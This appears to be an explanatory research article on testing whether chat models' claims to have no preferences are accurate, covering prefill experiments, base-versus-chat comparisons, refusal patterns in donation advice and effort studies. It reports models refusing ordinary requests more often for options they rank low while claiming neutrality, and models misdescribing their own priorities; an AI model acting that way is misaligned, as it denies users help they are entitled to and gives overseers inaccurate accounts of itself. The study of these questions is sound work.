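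This is good evidence that the models have rankings. When a text argues for blockbusters, the easiest continuation is to pick blockbusters, so a model that still chooses indie games must have a tendency strong enough to outweigh the text. A general habit of hedging or contradicting would appear equally often whichever option the text supported, and an undecided model would have no usual choice to return to.

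The models might also have resisted because the text didn't sound like them. To check this, Wang and colleagues had other models rewrite the insertions, each in its own style. The Claude models became much more likely to identify the text as foreign when asked afterwards. But resistance hardly changed on average once the researchers accounted for which option the text supported.

They caution that their experiments can't fully separate resistance caused by recognising an insertion from resistance caused by the model's ordinary habits. Resistance from habit is no problem for a study of disclaimers, because a stable habit of choosing one option counts as a preference. Position bias is a bigger concern. The instructions for the rewordings didn't require the options to change places, so some of the seven-out-of-seven choices may reflect the order of the options. The same bias would also lead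 a model to return to its original option after an insertion.

How often Opus resisted the inserted text depended heavily on where it was placed. In roughly 650 trials of each kind, Opus resisted opposing reasoning 312 times, an opposing earlier answer 210 times, and an opposing start to the answer 74 times. This may be partly because the inserted reasoning was still tentative when it broke off, while the inserted answers committed to an option in the first sentence.

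Opus usually went along with a firm opening, even on questions where it had chosen the other option seven times out of seven. So if the chatbot accepts an opening that favours the list, that is very little evidence against a preference for the poem. Switching to the poem after finishing the sentence is much stronger evidence of that preference.

Sometimes the disclaimer also came back. After an opening that praised satin sheets, Opus completed the phrase, then objected that it had no sense of touch and couldn't genuinely prefer a texture. It then leaned towards cotton, its usual choice. In another case, Opus judged that an answer was not its own because the answer stated a snack preference, and explained that it normally acknowledges having none. Yet the question was in the test only because Opus had picked the same snack in all seven rewordings. Those rewordings had pressed it to choose,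 so the disclaimer may accurately describe what Opus says when nobody presses it, but it is a poor guide to whether Opus has a usual choice.

### What the filter leaves out

The experiment provides much less evidence about indecision, because the researchers kept only the questions on which a model was consistent. A model that picked at random would give the same answer seven times on one question in 64, or about 24 of the 1,527, so luck can't explain the 652 on which Opus was consistent. But a model that picked one option 80% of the time on a question would have only about a 21% chance of giving the same answer seven times, so the filter removes most mild preferences along with any real indecision.

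Opus failed on the other 875 questions, which are more interesting for a study of disclaimers. It failed a question if even one of the seven replies declined to choose, called the options equal or picked the other option, so these failures could mean quite different things.

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues grouped questions by how many of Opus's seven answers agreed, then inserted openings that went against its more common choice. Opus's resistance to all three kinds of insertion rose steeply as agreement increased. This would be expected if an undecided model follows whichever choice the opening favors.

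However, a weak preference would also produce low resistance. Testing openings in both directions could help distinguish it from indecision. A chatbot that slightly prefers the poem should abandon an opening that favours the list a little more often than one that favours the poem, while an undecided chatbot should abandon both about equally often. Detecting a small difference takes many trials, particularly if the chatbot almost never abandons either opening.

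### Which models accept a prefill

Access is now the main obstacle with commercial models. Anthropic accepts prefills on Claude 4.5 and earlier models, but later models return an error. It has retired Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms and deprecated Opus 4.5, and the replacements it recommends for both don't accept prefills.

Some other developers still support the method. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* includes a beta setting that makes an answer start with text the user supplies, and Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* describes a similar one for Qwen models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can start its answer with any text.

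An interface may accept the supplied text without the model continuing from it. Wang and colleagues tested 75 combinations of model and provider with unfinished sentences, and only 23 continued the sentence in all three tests. A model can fail by starting again with a greeting or by repeating the supplied words, and either would let the disclaimer appear in its usual place. Running this check before the main experiment takes only a few minutes.

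On newer Claude models, researchers can still write earlier assistant messages themselves, which partly substitutes for starting the model's answer. They could invent a turn in which the chatbot agrees to pick one of the tasks, then add a user message asking which one. This is neutral as long as the invented turn doesn't name a task. It works best in a conversation written from scratch, because existing messages can be hard to change. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that, for many accounts and models, the interface rejects changes to messages that come before a recorded piece of Claude's reasoning unless the developer agrees to drop that reasoning.

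Another substitute is a structured output that allows only the listed options, but this is a forced choice with stricter enforcement. Instructing the model to begin with certain words is even weaker, because the model may ignore the instruction.

### Prefills and reasoning models

On the Claude models that accept a prefill, using one switches off extended reasoning, so the result applies only to answers that the model gives immediately. Even in the experiment with Opus 4.5, the "reasoning" was an imitation that the researchers placed in the visible answer while the model's own reasoning was off. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects prefills, and users can't turn off its reasoning.

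Researchers have more control over open-weight models. They can leave the reasoning empty by inserting the marker that ends it, then start the answer, but this doesn't always stop the model from reasoning. Casademunt and colleagues inserted the marker for a Qwen3 model that its developers had not trained to answer without reasoning, and the model produced a reasoning trace anyway. They found prefills particularly ineffective on models of this kind.

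It may be better to let the model reason first and then start its answer with a neutral opening such as "I'd choose the". The researcher should then sort the results by how the reasoning ended. If it settled on the poem, the opening adds almost nothing. If it ended in a decision to disclaim, the opening contradicts it, and the model may follow the opening, return to the disclaimer or pick whichever task the reasoning mentioned last. If the model keeps choosing the poem across many separate pieces of reasoning, including ones that mention the list last, the choice is much harder to attribute to the opening.

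## Comparing the model before and after post-training

With open models, a researcher can also check whether the base model already ranked the poem above the list. If both versions rank the tasks the same way and only the chat model disclaims having a preference, post-training added the disclaimer to an existing ranking.

There are three other possible outcomes.

| Base model | Chat model, which disclaims | What this supports |
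|---|---|---|
| Ranks the tasks | Ranks them the same way | Post-training added the disclaimer and left the ranking alone |
| No ranking | Ranks the tasks | Post-training produced both the ranking and a disclaimer that contradicts it |
| Ranks the tasks | No ranking | Post-training erased the ranking, so the disclaimer may now be accurate |
| No ranking | No ranking | Real indecision, unless the method failed to detect a ranking |

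Whether the disclaimer is accurate depends only on the chat model. If the chat model reliably picks the poem, it has a preference, even if the base model had none. The base model only helps explain where the ranking and the disclaimer came from.

A ranking shared by the base model and the chat model could just reflect a common association between words that post-training left in place. Both learned from the same books and web pages, where people probably write more warmly about poems than about alphabetizing. The base model therefore needs the same checks for arbitrary rules as the chat model.

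### Running the comparison

The OLMo families are particularly useful for this test because their developers publish the model after each stage of post-training. The stages are supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning. Many other open models are available only as a base model and a finished chat model.

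The researcher needs three sets of measurements: the base model in plain text, the chat model in the same plain text, and the chat model in its usual chat format. Comparing the first two shows what post-training changed when the format is the same, and comparing the last two shows what the format changes. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) used this design to test factual knowledge. The base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.88 and the chat version 0.59, but the two had received different kinds of prompt. The study then tested the chat version with the base model's prompt as well, and only then concluded that the chat version had lost factual knowledge.

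The prompt has to show the base model what kind of text should follow. It can begin with several completed examples, such as a questionnaire where somebody has chosen between tea and coffee and between hiking and swimming, and end with the choice between the poem and the list. The example answers should be A and B equally often, in no obvious order, because the model may continue any pattern it finds. The examples also shouldn't suggest a particular taste, since somebody who has just chosen a novel over a spreadsheet will probably choose the poem too. The researcher should try several sets of examples and give the same ones to the chat model.

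Pronouns cause another difficulty because a base model has no fixed convention about whom "I" and "you" refer to. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies how models come to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. In its main experiment, the user says "I believe the answer is (B)". For this reason, the paper's comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training uses "The answer is (B)" instead. A similar prompt for the poem and the list could end with "The preferred task is (". This doesn't specify who prefers the task, so the researcher should check that the chat model ranks the tasks the same way when the question says "you".

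The next step is to read the log-probabilities of the two labels in both orders and fit a utility to each task, separately for each version of the model. The correlation between the two sets of utilities shows how similar the rankings are. It will be below 1 even if post-training changed nothing, because both rankings contain noise. The highest correlation to expect is roughly:

r_max = √(r_base × r_chat)

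Here r_base is the correlation between two measurements of the base model's ranking, made with different wordings, and r_chat is the same for the chat model. If they are 0.5 and 0.9, r_max is about 0.67, so an observed correlation of 0.6 would be close to the maximum. But ten tasks are too few for this test, because two unrelated sets of ten utilities will have a correlation above 0.63 or below -0.63 about one time in 20. With 50 tasks, that threshold falls to about 0.28. Even a high correlation could hide a reversal between the poem and the list, so the researcher should also compare the two models' utility gaps for that pair.

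A base model may also not have learned to answer multiple-choice questions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, always began post-training with supervised fine-tuning because it teaches the model to give an option number where the answer should be. A base model that hasn't learned this may choose by position, and averaging over both orders of the options would turn its answers into an even split. One control is to add questions with a known answer in the same format, such as which of two words is longer. If the base model chooses by position there too, it can't do the task in this format, and its even split between the poem and the list is not evidence that it has no ranking.

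### Whose preference a base model shows

A base model continues text in whatever voice the text suggests. If the prompt reads like an interview with a poet, "the poem" is a likely continuation, while "the list" is more likely if it reads like a post by a librarian who finds sorting relaxing. The base model's answer is therefore not good evidence of a preference that the chat model still has but was trained to deny.

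Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that a base model's output may not be an attempt to answer the question. Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer to explain the mistake, so a base model may continue "Answer:" with a wrong option because such text exists. They discuss reasoning, where the output can at least be compared with a correct answer, but a question about taste has many plausible answers because different writers would answer it differently.

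When a base model writes as an AI, it is usually telling a story. Šekrst found that 74% of the passages in which the OLMo 2 base model spoke as an AI came from prompts to continue a story about a chatbot. When the prompt was just a question followed by "A:", the model spoke as an AI in only 0.8% of continuations. Pythia 410M, a model trained on text from before chatbots were common, did so in 62 of 42,500 continuations, and all 62 were accidental. Pythia was more likely to continue as somebody discussing meditation or answering a reporter.

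A researcher should therefore vary the implied speaker as well as the wording. If the base model picks the poem whether the prompt suggests a poet, a librarian or nobody in particular, it has a general lean towards the poem. If its choice depends on the speaker, it has no single ranking to compare with the chat model's, and an average over speakers mostly reflects which speakers the researcher chose.

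The chat model has the opposite problem, because removing the chat format can also remove the disclaimer. Šekrst asked ten questions about the model's nature and inner life, including "Do you have preferences of your own?" The finished OLMo 2 chat model gave denials 58.8% of the time in its chat format but 36.0% in plain text. The base model's rate was 41.2%, so a researcher who used only plain text would conclude that post-training had added no denials. These rates come from searching for words such as "no", which are common in any text, so the base model's 41.2% doesn't mean it disclaims that often. Plain text is also unfamiliar to a chat model, which could change its answers in other ways.

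The researcher should count disclaimers in the chat format and compare the base and chat models' preference rankings in plain text, then check whether the chat model's ranking also holds in the chat format. If the chat model's ranking matches the base model's in plain text but disappears in the chat format, the model can still produce the old ranking, but the assistant persona doesn't follow it.

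Base models may also have learned disclaimers from their pretraining text, since recent web pages include chatbot transcripts. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* notes that strong patterns of denial appear even in open models that nobody directly trained to produce them. A base model's disclaimer may therefore be an imitation of a chatbot's, so it isn't necessarily more candid than the chat model's.

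### False alarms in a base model

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows how easily a base model can seem to reveal something that post-training has hidden. It studies reports of internal states, not preferences. The researchers inserted the activation pattern for a concept, such as bread, into a running model and asked whether it detected an injected thought. They also asked the same question when they had inserted nothing.

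The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials with an insertion and 42.3% of trials without one, so its answers contained no information about whether there had been an insertion. The chat version reported an injected thought in only 10.8% of trials with an insertion, at one of the insertion strengths tested, but it gave no false alarms. Without the false alarm rates, someone might conclude that the base model was much better at noticing its internal states and that post-training had taught it not to report them.

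The researchers then tested each published stage of OLMo 3.1 32B. The base model and the version after supervised fine-tuning both gave many false alarms and could not distinguish trials with an insertion from trials without one. The version after DPO was the first to detect a moderate share of the insertions with almost no false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the ability came from the contrast between better and worse answers, because fine-tuning on the better answers alone did not produce it.

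Post-training also seems to have suppressed some accurate reports. When the researchers suppressed the refusal response that Gemma had learned, true detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. So the same training appears to have created the ability to detect and made the model less likely to report what it detected. If preferences work in a similar way, which this experiment doesn't show, finding no ranking in the base model wouldn't show that the chat model's disclaimer is accurate, because post-training could have produced both a ranking and the disclaimer that denies it.

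For the poem and the list, placebo pairs serve as the control, as the trials without an insertion did. If the base model leans just as strongly in those pairs, its lean towards the poem is no more informative than Gemma's 40%. Researchers who suppress refusals in a chat model also need placebo pairs, because the rise in false alarms shows that the intervention can produce unfounded answers as well as accurate ones.

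### How post-training changes preferences and values

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) comes closest of any study to following a preference through training. In each prompt, a user tells the model that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks it must do, one harmless and one harmful. The text stops just before the user gives the result. A model that predicts a fair coin should give heads and tails equal probability, whichever task each one stands for. This test works on a base model because nobody asks the model what it prefers, so it has no occasion to give a disclaimer.

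Nguyen paired ten harmless tasks with ten harmful ones, and varied the order of the tasks and which task was assigned to heads. Base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families stayed close to an even split, with one mild exception. Most of the chat models favoured the coin result that led to the harmless task. Among the six that Nguyen examined more closely, that result's average share ranged from 54% for Llama 3.1 8B to 83% for Qwen 2.5 14B. When asked directly which task they would prefer, all six favoured the harmless one in every pair and in both orders.

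In the plain-text version of the test on OLMo 3.1 32B, the bias was absent from both the base model and the supervised fine-tuned model, and appeared at the DPO stage. A related OLMo model, trained for reasoning, went through the same stages without acquiring the bias. Its DPO data compared stronger and weaker reasoning, while the first model's data compared chat replies, so the content of the training seems to matter more than the stage.

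This is good evidence that post-training can create a preference the base model lacked. But developers deliberately train models to avoid harmful tasks, and they have no obvious reason to train a preference between a poem and a list. Predicting a coin flip also differs from making a choice, although in these six models the bias tended to be larger for pairs with a stronger direct preference.

In the smaller OLMo 2 model that Šekrst studied, the vocabulary of denial appeared at supervised fine-tuning. If a single model learned its disclaimers at that stage and its preferences later, at DPO, the statement that it has no preferences would be accurate after the first stage and false after the second. This is speculation, since the fine-tuning and DPO results come from different models and concern different questions, but published checkpoints make it possible to test.

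Post-training can both create and remove a political lean. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B on survey answers, using a different mixture of Democratic and Republican majority opinions for each. Among answers that matched either party's majority, the Democratic share ranged from 0% to 99% across the copies. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought all 11 back to an even split, whereas DPO on a balanced mixture left their shares almost unchanged. A model with an even split could still lean firmly towards different parties on different questions, so checking whether a preference has gone requires looking at its answers to individual questions.

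Post-training can also strengthen something already present in the base model. Chen and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another, in Llama 3.1 8B. Of the ten early heads that did most to carry a stated opinion into the answer, seven were the same in the base and chat versions. But the chat version's top ten had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model, on a scale where 1 would fully account for the change in the answer. Heads that retrieve the answer had almost the same effect in both versions. If preferences behave like this, a 55% lean towards the poem could become a 90% lean. A correlation between rankings wouldn't show this change if all the gaps between preferences grew in proportion, so the researcher should also report the size of the gaps.

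Post-training can move different model families in opposite directions. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave models situations where a person's own preference conflicts with a local custom, such as wanting to keep one's shoes on in a home where guests take them off. Post-training moved Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, towards letting people follow their own preference, while it moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards following the custom. The preferences belong to the characters, so the experiment measures how a model resolves such conflicts for other people, not what it would choose for itself.

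Part of the change might also come from the model learning to do the task. Borah and colleagues randomised the order of the options, so a base model that chose mainly by position would split its choices almost evenly. If post-training then taught it to respond to the content, the result would look like a shift in values towards whichever side the chat model favoured.

Post-training also doesn't always make models deny more. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave a questionnaire to 67 models before and after post-training. Agreement with warm statements about oneself, such as finding happiness in little things, rose in 62 of the 67, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement with statements about distress, loss of control or a desire for power hardly changed on average, but in individual models it rose or fell by as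 much as 0.4. The questionnaire measured self-descriptions rather than choices, but the results show that a researcher can't assume which kinds of statement a particular model's training has suppressed.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have measured a model's preference ranking and its disclaimers together at each stage of training. Šekrst tracked denials but not choices between options, and Nguyen tracked one preference but not disclaimers. It is therefore plausible but untested that training adds a disclaimer and leaves the ranking unchanged, the first outcome in the table, for ordinary tasks like the poem and the list.

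A researcher could test this on the published OLMo checkpoints. At each stage after the base model, they could measure how often the model disclaims preferences in free-text chat replies, then fit a ranking of 50 harmless tasks in both chat and plain-text formats. For the base model, they could fit only a plain-text ranking. If the disclaimer rate jumped at one stage while the ranking stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that training added the disclaimer without changing the model's preferences. If the ranking appeared at a later stage than the disclaimer, the model would have started disclaiming preferences before it had any.

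Outsiders can't run this test on the leading commercial models because the companies don't release the base versions. Anthropic has run the coin-flip test on both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Nguyen, the base version treated the coin as fair and the chat version favoured the harmless task, but this result covers only a preference Anthropic would want Claude to have.

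## Checking whether refusals, advice and effort follow the ranking

Forced choices, token probabilities and prefills all begin with a question about the options. If the model really ranks the poem above the list, the ranking may also affect conversations where nobody asks what it prefers. To find out, a researcher measures the ranking in one set of conversations, makes ordinary requests in another, and checks whether the ranking predicts the replies. The researcher might ask for advice, for help that the model could refuse, or for work that it could do well or badly.

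### Why the conversations must be separate

If the chatbot picks the poem and then, in the same conversation, advises a user to write one, the advice may simply follow from the earlier answer. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured this kind of priming in 22 open-weight models. Each conversation began with a yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, with either "Yes" or "No" supplied as the model's answer. The model then got a different question about the same subject, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby.

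The two versions of each conversation differed by one token, and that difference shifted the second answer. Some answers moved closer to the first one and others moved further away, so priming could create a match between ranking and behaviour or hide one. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models tended to keep an initial choice despite contrary advice when they could see that choice.

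### Advice about donations

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a large test of this kind in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They used five leading models from two companies, labelled Models A to E. They asked each model to choose between 72 possible donation recipients in all 2,556 pairs, five times per pair, alternating the order. Because early trials had produced many refusals, they used prefills and repeated each question until the model named one of the two, up to 100 times.

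They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which were devised for chess and rise with each win. In other conversations, they asked the models to rank 36 of the recipients directly. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 in every model. As a control, they had the models sort the names alphabetically. The alphabetical order was almost unrelated to the value ranking (0.06 to 0.09), so the models weren't just favouring names near the start of the alphabet.

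Slama and colleagues then posed as a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery and asked which of two recipients to give it to. The models' recommendations correlated with their rankings at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 recipients, the correlation between rank and amount was 0.80 to 0.91.

These correlations might show only that the models have consistent opinions about which recipients do the most good. The ranking question was which recipient had "the most positive impact on the world", which is almost the same as asking where to send a donation, and the $100,000 request included an instruction to give more to more useful recipients. The correlations are still good evidence against instability, because a model that chose haphazardly could not be this consistent.

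A test of the poem and the list should therefore separate the two questions more clearly. The researcher could ask the chatbot in some conversations which task it would rather do, and in others have a user say that both tasks need doing and ask which to start with. If the chatbot nearly always recommends starting with the poem, its ranking may be influencing its advice. It might also have learned that people prefer to start with the poem, so the researcher still has to ask separately what most people would choose.

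### Refusals that depend on the options

The refusals were more relevant to disclaimers than the advice was. Slama and colleagues repeated the $1,000 question without prefills and counted how many attempts each model needed to name a recipient. All five needed more attempts when they had ranked the recipients lower, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. The prompts contained no instruction to act on the rankings.

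As with disclaimers, a blanket rule should make refusals about equally common for every pair, while indecision should concentrate them on pairs that are close in the ranking, whether near the top or the bottom. Slama and colleagues fitted an equation that helps to check these predictions:

attempts = β₀ + β₁L₁ + β₂L₂ + β₃L₁L₂

L₁ and L₂ are the two recipients' ratings, measured in standard deviations from the average. The table uses the published coefficients to show the predicted change in the number of attempts for three kinds of pair, compared with a pair of average recipients. "High" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below the average.

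| Model | Both low | One high, one low | Both high |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.3 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| B | +4.0 | −0.7 | −2.7 |
| C | +8.9 | −2.8 | −3.3 |
| D | +43.3 | −8.2 | −26.9 |
| E | +21.0 | −6.0 | −9.1 |

Two low-ranked recipients are as close to each other as two high-ranked ones, but every model refused far more often for the low-ranked pair. Indecision about close pairs can't explain that difference. Such indecision may still play a small part in Model A's refusals, since Model A refused slightly more often for two high-ranked recipients than for a mixed pair. The equation explains only 5% to 31% of the variation in attempts, so it is a rough guide.

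A person asked to choose between two charities they distrust might decline to recommend either. A preference would have caused that refusal, even if they politely said the decision was not theirs to make.

The reasons the models gave for refusing also changed with the ranking. Slama and colleagues had another language model sort the refusals by stated reason. In Models C, D and E, claims of neutrality made up 27% to 30% of refusals for the lowest-ranked quarter of recipients, but only 1% to 2% for the highest-ranked quarter. The share that called the choice the user's personal decision rose from 51–61% to 96–99%. The pairs that were hardest to get an answer on count most in these shares, because a single question could contribute as many as 100 refusals.

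Being neutral between recipients means treating them alike. If a model mostly invokes neutrality for recipients it ranks low, its claim of neutrality depends on the ranking it is supposed to set aside. The wording of refusals isn't enough to reveal this. Model B cited neutrality in 87% to 94% of its refusals in every quarter of the ranking, but its refusal rate still followed the ranking, with a correlation of 0.76.

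Detecting this pattern requires comparing replies. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 otherwise identical prompts about Americans. Language models that judged the refusals for bias one at a time could not detect the difference, because each refusal was unremarkable by itself.

The same comparison works for disclaimers. Suppose the chatbot says it has no preference 95% of the time when both tasks are tedious and 40% of the time when both are creative. If the tasks within each pair are equally close in its ranking, neither a blanket habit of disclaiming preferences nor simple indecision would produce that gap.

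### Other reasons for uneven refusals

A correlation between rank and refusal doesn't show that the low rank caused the refusals. If a recipient is politically contested, a model may rank it low because the training data contained a lot of criticism of it, and refuse to recommend it because the model was trained to be cautious about contested subjects. The model could then be applying the same rule to every contested recipient. Slama and colleagues don't reveal what kind of entity they used, so outsiders can't check how controversial the low-ranked ones were.

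Control groups can help separate controversy from preference. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models hypothetical violations of international law and swapped which country was the aggressor. They compared countries in conflict or political tension with fictional countries and with uncontested pairs such as France and Germany. All seven models were less even-handed about the countries in conflict or tension than about the controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points on a scale from 0 (even treatment) to 15.

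Much of the unevenness in some models came from declining to answer, or calling the scenario false, when one country was the aggressor but not when the other was. A model that calls a scenario false may consider the attack implausible, which is a factual belief and doesn't have to involve favouring either country.

A donation test could similarly include invented charities and well-known, uncontroversial ones. If unfamiliarity causes refusals, they should be common for the invented charities. If controversy is the cause, the model should rarely refuse when the charity is uncontroversial, wherever it falls in the ranking. A preference becomes a much more likely explanation if refusals still rise as rank falls among the well-known, uncontroversial charities alone.

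Refusals can also protect a group. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) made 800 requests for harmful text about each of 41 groups, changing only the group's name. The three models they tested, all from 2024, generally refused more often when the target was a historically marginalised group, such as transgender people, than when it was men or Americans. These extra refusals don't show that the models ranked transgender people lower.

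The researcher should therefore test requests that would help each entity and others that would hurt it. A model that ranks a charity low should be more reluctant to recommend it but no more reluctant to criticise it, while a model that is cautious about the subject should be reluctant to do either. Legal rules can also produce a one-sided pattern. Sanctions, for example, are one possible reason for Llama's refusals about North Korea.

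In a second experiment by Slama and colleagues, the link between refusals and ranking changed with the kind of request. They gave the models true-or-false reading questions from a benchmark called BoolQ. The user promised to donate a $1,000 prize to a named recipient if the answer was right. Models A and B never refused. Model C again refused more often for recipients it ranked low (a correlation of 0.69), but Model D now refused more often for those it ranked high (−0.54). Model E showed no clear pattern.

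Model C was also more likely to object that answering would be cheating when the prize would go to a low-ranked recipient. A rule against cheating should apply whoever gets the prize, so it can't fully explain those refusals. But Model D's reversal means that refusals don't always indicate a low ranking, even in the same model.

### Deferring a decision and describing its costs

Some tasks let a model decline by deferring. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) described patients to GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek R1. The models could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. In separate prompts, they estimated the probability of illness and stated how bad each kind of mistake would be.

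Those statements imply a decision. Suppose a model's stated penalties are 10 for missing an illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of illness is p, ruling it out has an expected penalty of 10p and diagnosing it has an expected penalty of 1 − p. The model should rule out illness below 5%, defer between 5% and 50%, and diagnose illness above 50%. If it estimates 80% and defers, its decision is inconsistent with those penalties.

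The stated costs matched between 24% and 60% of the decisions, depending on the model and on whether the question about costs described a particular patient. Costs that Yamin and colleagues inferred from the decisions matched 61% to 82%. The inferred costs had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to those same decisions. For Llama, they matched only about one percentage point more of the decisions than the costs it stated for particular patients.

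In this experiment, the models often described their priorities wrongly, even though they weren't denying that they had any. So when a disclaimer conflicts with a model's choices, the model may have been trained to deny having preferences, or it may be bad at describing how it chooses.

Some of the models deferred almost every time in the basic version of the task, but they deferred less often when the prompt included their own probability estimate from a separate conversation. They could already produce that estimate, so the lack of one wasn't why they had deferred. But adding the estimate also changed the trade-offs implied by their decisions, so the drop in deferrals doesn't necessarily show why they had deferred before.

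### Effort for a preferred cause

A stronger test is whether a model does better work when a good result would benefit something it ranks highly. When Slama and colleagues used prefills to make the models answer every BoolQ question, accuracy rose with the recipient's ranking in Models B and C (correlations of 0.55 and 0.64) and fell slightly in Model D (−0.24). Models A and E showed no significant relationship.

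Even a correlation of 0.64 can accompany a small effect, because correlation measures how regular a relationship is, not how large. Model C's accuracy was 88.9% for the recipients it ranked lowest and 89.5% for those it ranked highest, a difference of about 64 questions out of 9,427, which no user would notice.

On longer tasks, the researchers found no significant effect of recipient rank in any model. They used 16 hacking challenges and 53 general assistant tasks that required tools such as web search, and ran each task with a model's five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked recipients. They had too few runs to detect small differences, so these results are evidence only against large ones.

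Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results. Training in helpfulness may push a model to do its best whoever benefits, which would hide the effect of a preference. Or the ranking may consist of associations learned from text that are consistent enough to shape an answer about charities but don't give the model a goal. If the first explanation is right, a preference could appear when the pressure to be helpful is weaker. Under the second, there may be no underlying preference to find, although such associations might have larger effects in more capable models.

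Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a more thorough test of effort. They had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving 60 people from one country or another, and fitted rankings that correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Three other language models compared the texts without knowing which outcome each text would fund.

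The text written for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage. The judges called more than half of the 8,400 comparisons ties, so the outcomes seem to have made very little difference to the writing.

A null result like this could mean that the judges couldn't see differences in quality, or that the models couldn't write any better. Zhou and Ackerman tested both possibilities. Texts from a prompt urging the model to make its best effort beat texts from the ordinary prompt 76.8% of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a 61.2% win rate. The texts written for high-ranked outcomes did no better than those from the ordinary prompt, so the models still had room to improve. Larger gaps between the outcomes didn't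 reliably help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing.

Consequences did matter when they were harmful. A text whose success would fund a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against one written with no cause. Zhou and Ackerman chose these causes because training had probably taught models to avoid them, so the lower win rate may reflect a milder form of refusal. The result doesn't show that a model's own ranking affects its effort.

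These experiments concern outcomes that follow from the work, not preferences about the work itself, such as preferring the poem to the list. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) come closer to studying such preferences in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They asked five models, including GPT-4o, to rate their motivation for about 1,300 tasks from 0 to 100, and had them do the tasks in separate conversations. The ratings correlated at 0.33 with the quality of the work and at 0.31 with its apparent effort, as scored by a language model.

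But the tasks also differed in difficulty, and some, such as counting to a billion, were not feasible. A model might rate a task low because it can't do the task, then do it badly for the same reason. The ratings were strongly related to how capable the models said they were. A correlation of about 0.3 across such different tasks is therefore weak evidence that preference affects effort.

To avoid this problem with the poem and the list, the researcher could keep the task the same and change what follows it. The chatbot would always summarize the same article, but in half of the conversations the user would promise that it can write a poem afterwards, and in the other half that it can alphabetize a list. If judges prefer the summaries written before the poem, the prospect of the poem may have acted as an incentive. The experiment also needs a version that simply urges the chatbot to do its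 best. Without it, a null result might only mean that the judges can't tell better summaries from worse ones.

### What is left of the disclaimer

If the chatbot's ranking predicts its advice but doesn't affect its effort, its claim to have no preference misleads anyone who relies on the advice. A user who asks which of two charities to support, and hears that the chatbot is neutral, will reasonably expect it not to lean towards either. If it recommends the same charity in 19 out of 20 conversations, "I usually recommend this one" would be more accurate than "I have no preference".

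A model that disclaims a preference may still be right that it wouldn't work harder for one outcome than another. People who say they don't mind which charity gets the money often mean that they have no stake in the result and would work equally hard for either. Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that this is true of the seven models they tested, at least for the outcomes they offered. They argue that such preferences are therefore less alarming than they seem, because a model that won't work harder for an outcome is less likely to scheme to bring it about.

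The lack of effort doesn't make the chatbot undecided. An undecided model would have no stable ranking from which to predict its advice. The chatbot would have a settled judgement about which option is better but show no sign of wanting that option to win. If it said only "I have no preference", the user couldn't tell whether it was denying the judgement or the desire.

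## Letting the model choose a task and then do it

The disclaimer about the poem and the list concerns tasks the chatbot might do itself, so the most direct check is to have it choose one and do it. In one set of conversations, the researcher asks whether the chatbot minds which task it gets. In another, the researcher tells it to choose one of the same two tasks and complete it.

The researcher then has to compare the statements with the choices pair by pair, because totals can mislead. A chatbot could disclaim a preference on half of the pairs and choose consistently on half, and it would be wrong about every pair if those were the same half.

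### Setting up the choice

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang and colleagues offered models a choice of tasks in two ways. For simple tasks, they told the model to "pick one task to complete". For professional tasks, they said they would assign one of two and "we'd like to know which one you'd prefer". The first wording suits a study of disclaimers better because it doesn't mention preferences, so the model has little occasion to deny having any. Both prompts required the model to write A or B on the first line and then start work. If the work doesn't match the letter, the researcher should count the task the model actually did.

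The tasks on offer determine which preferences the test can detect. Most chat models consistently avoid harmful tasks, but this doesn't show whether they prefer poems or lists, so the pool of tasks should contain only harmless requests of the kind users really make. It should also include several poems and several lists, because with only one of each, the choice might depend on the subject of the poem.

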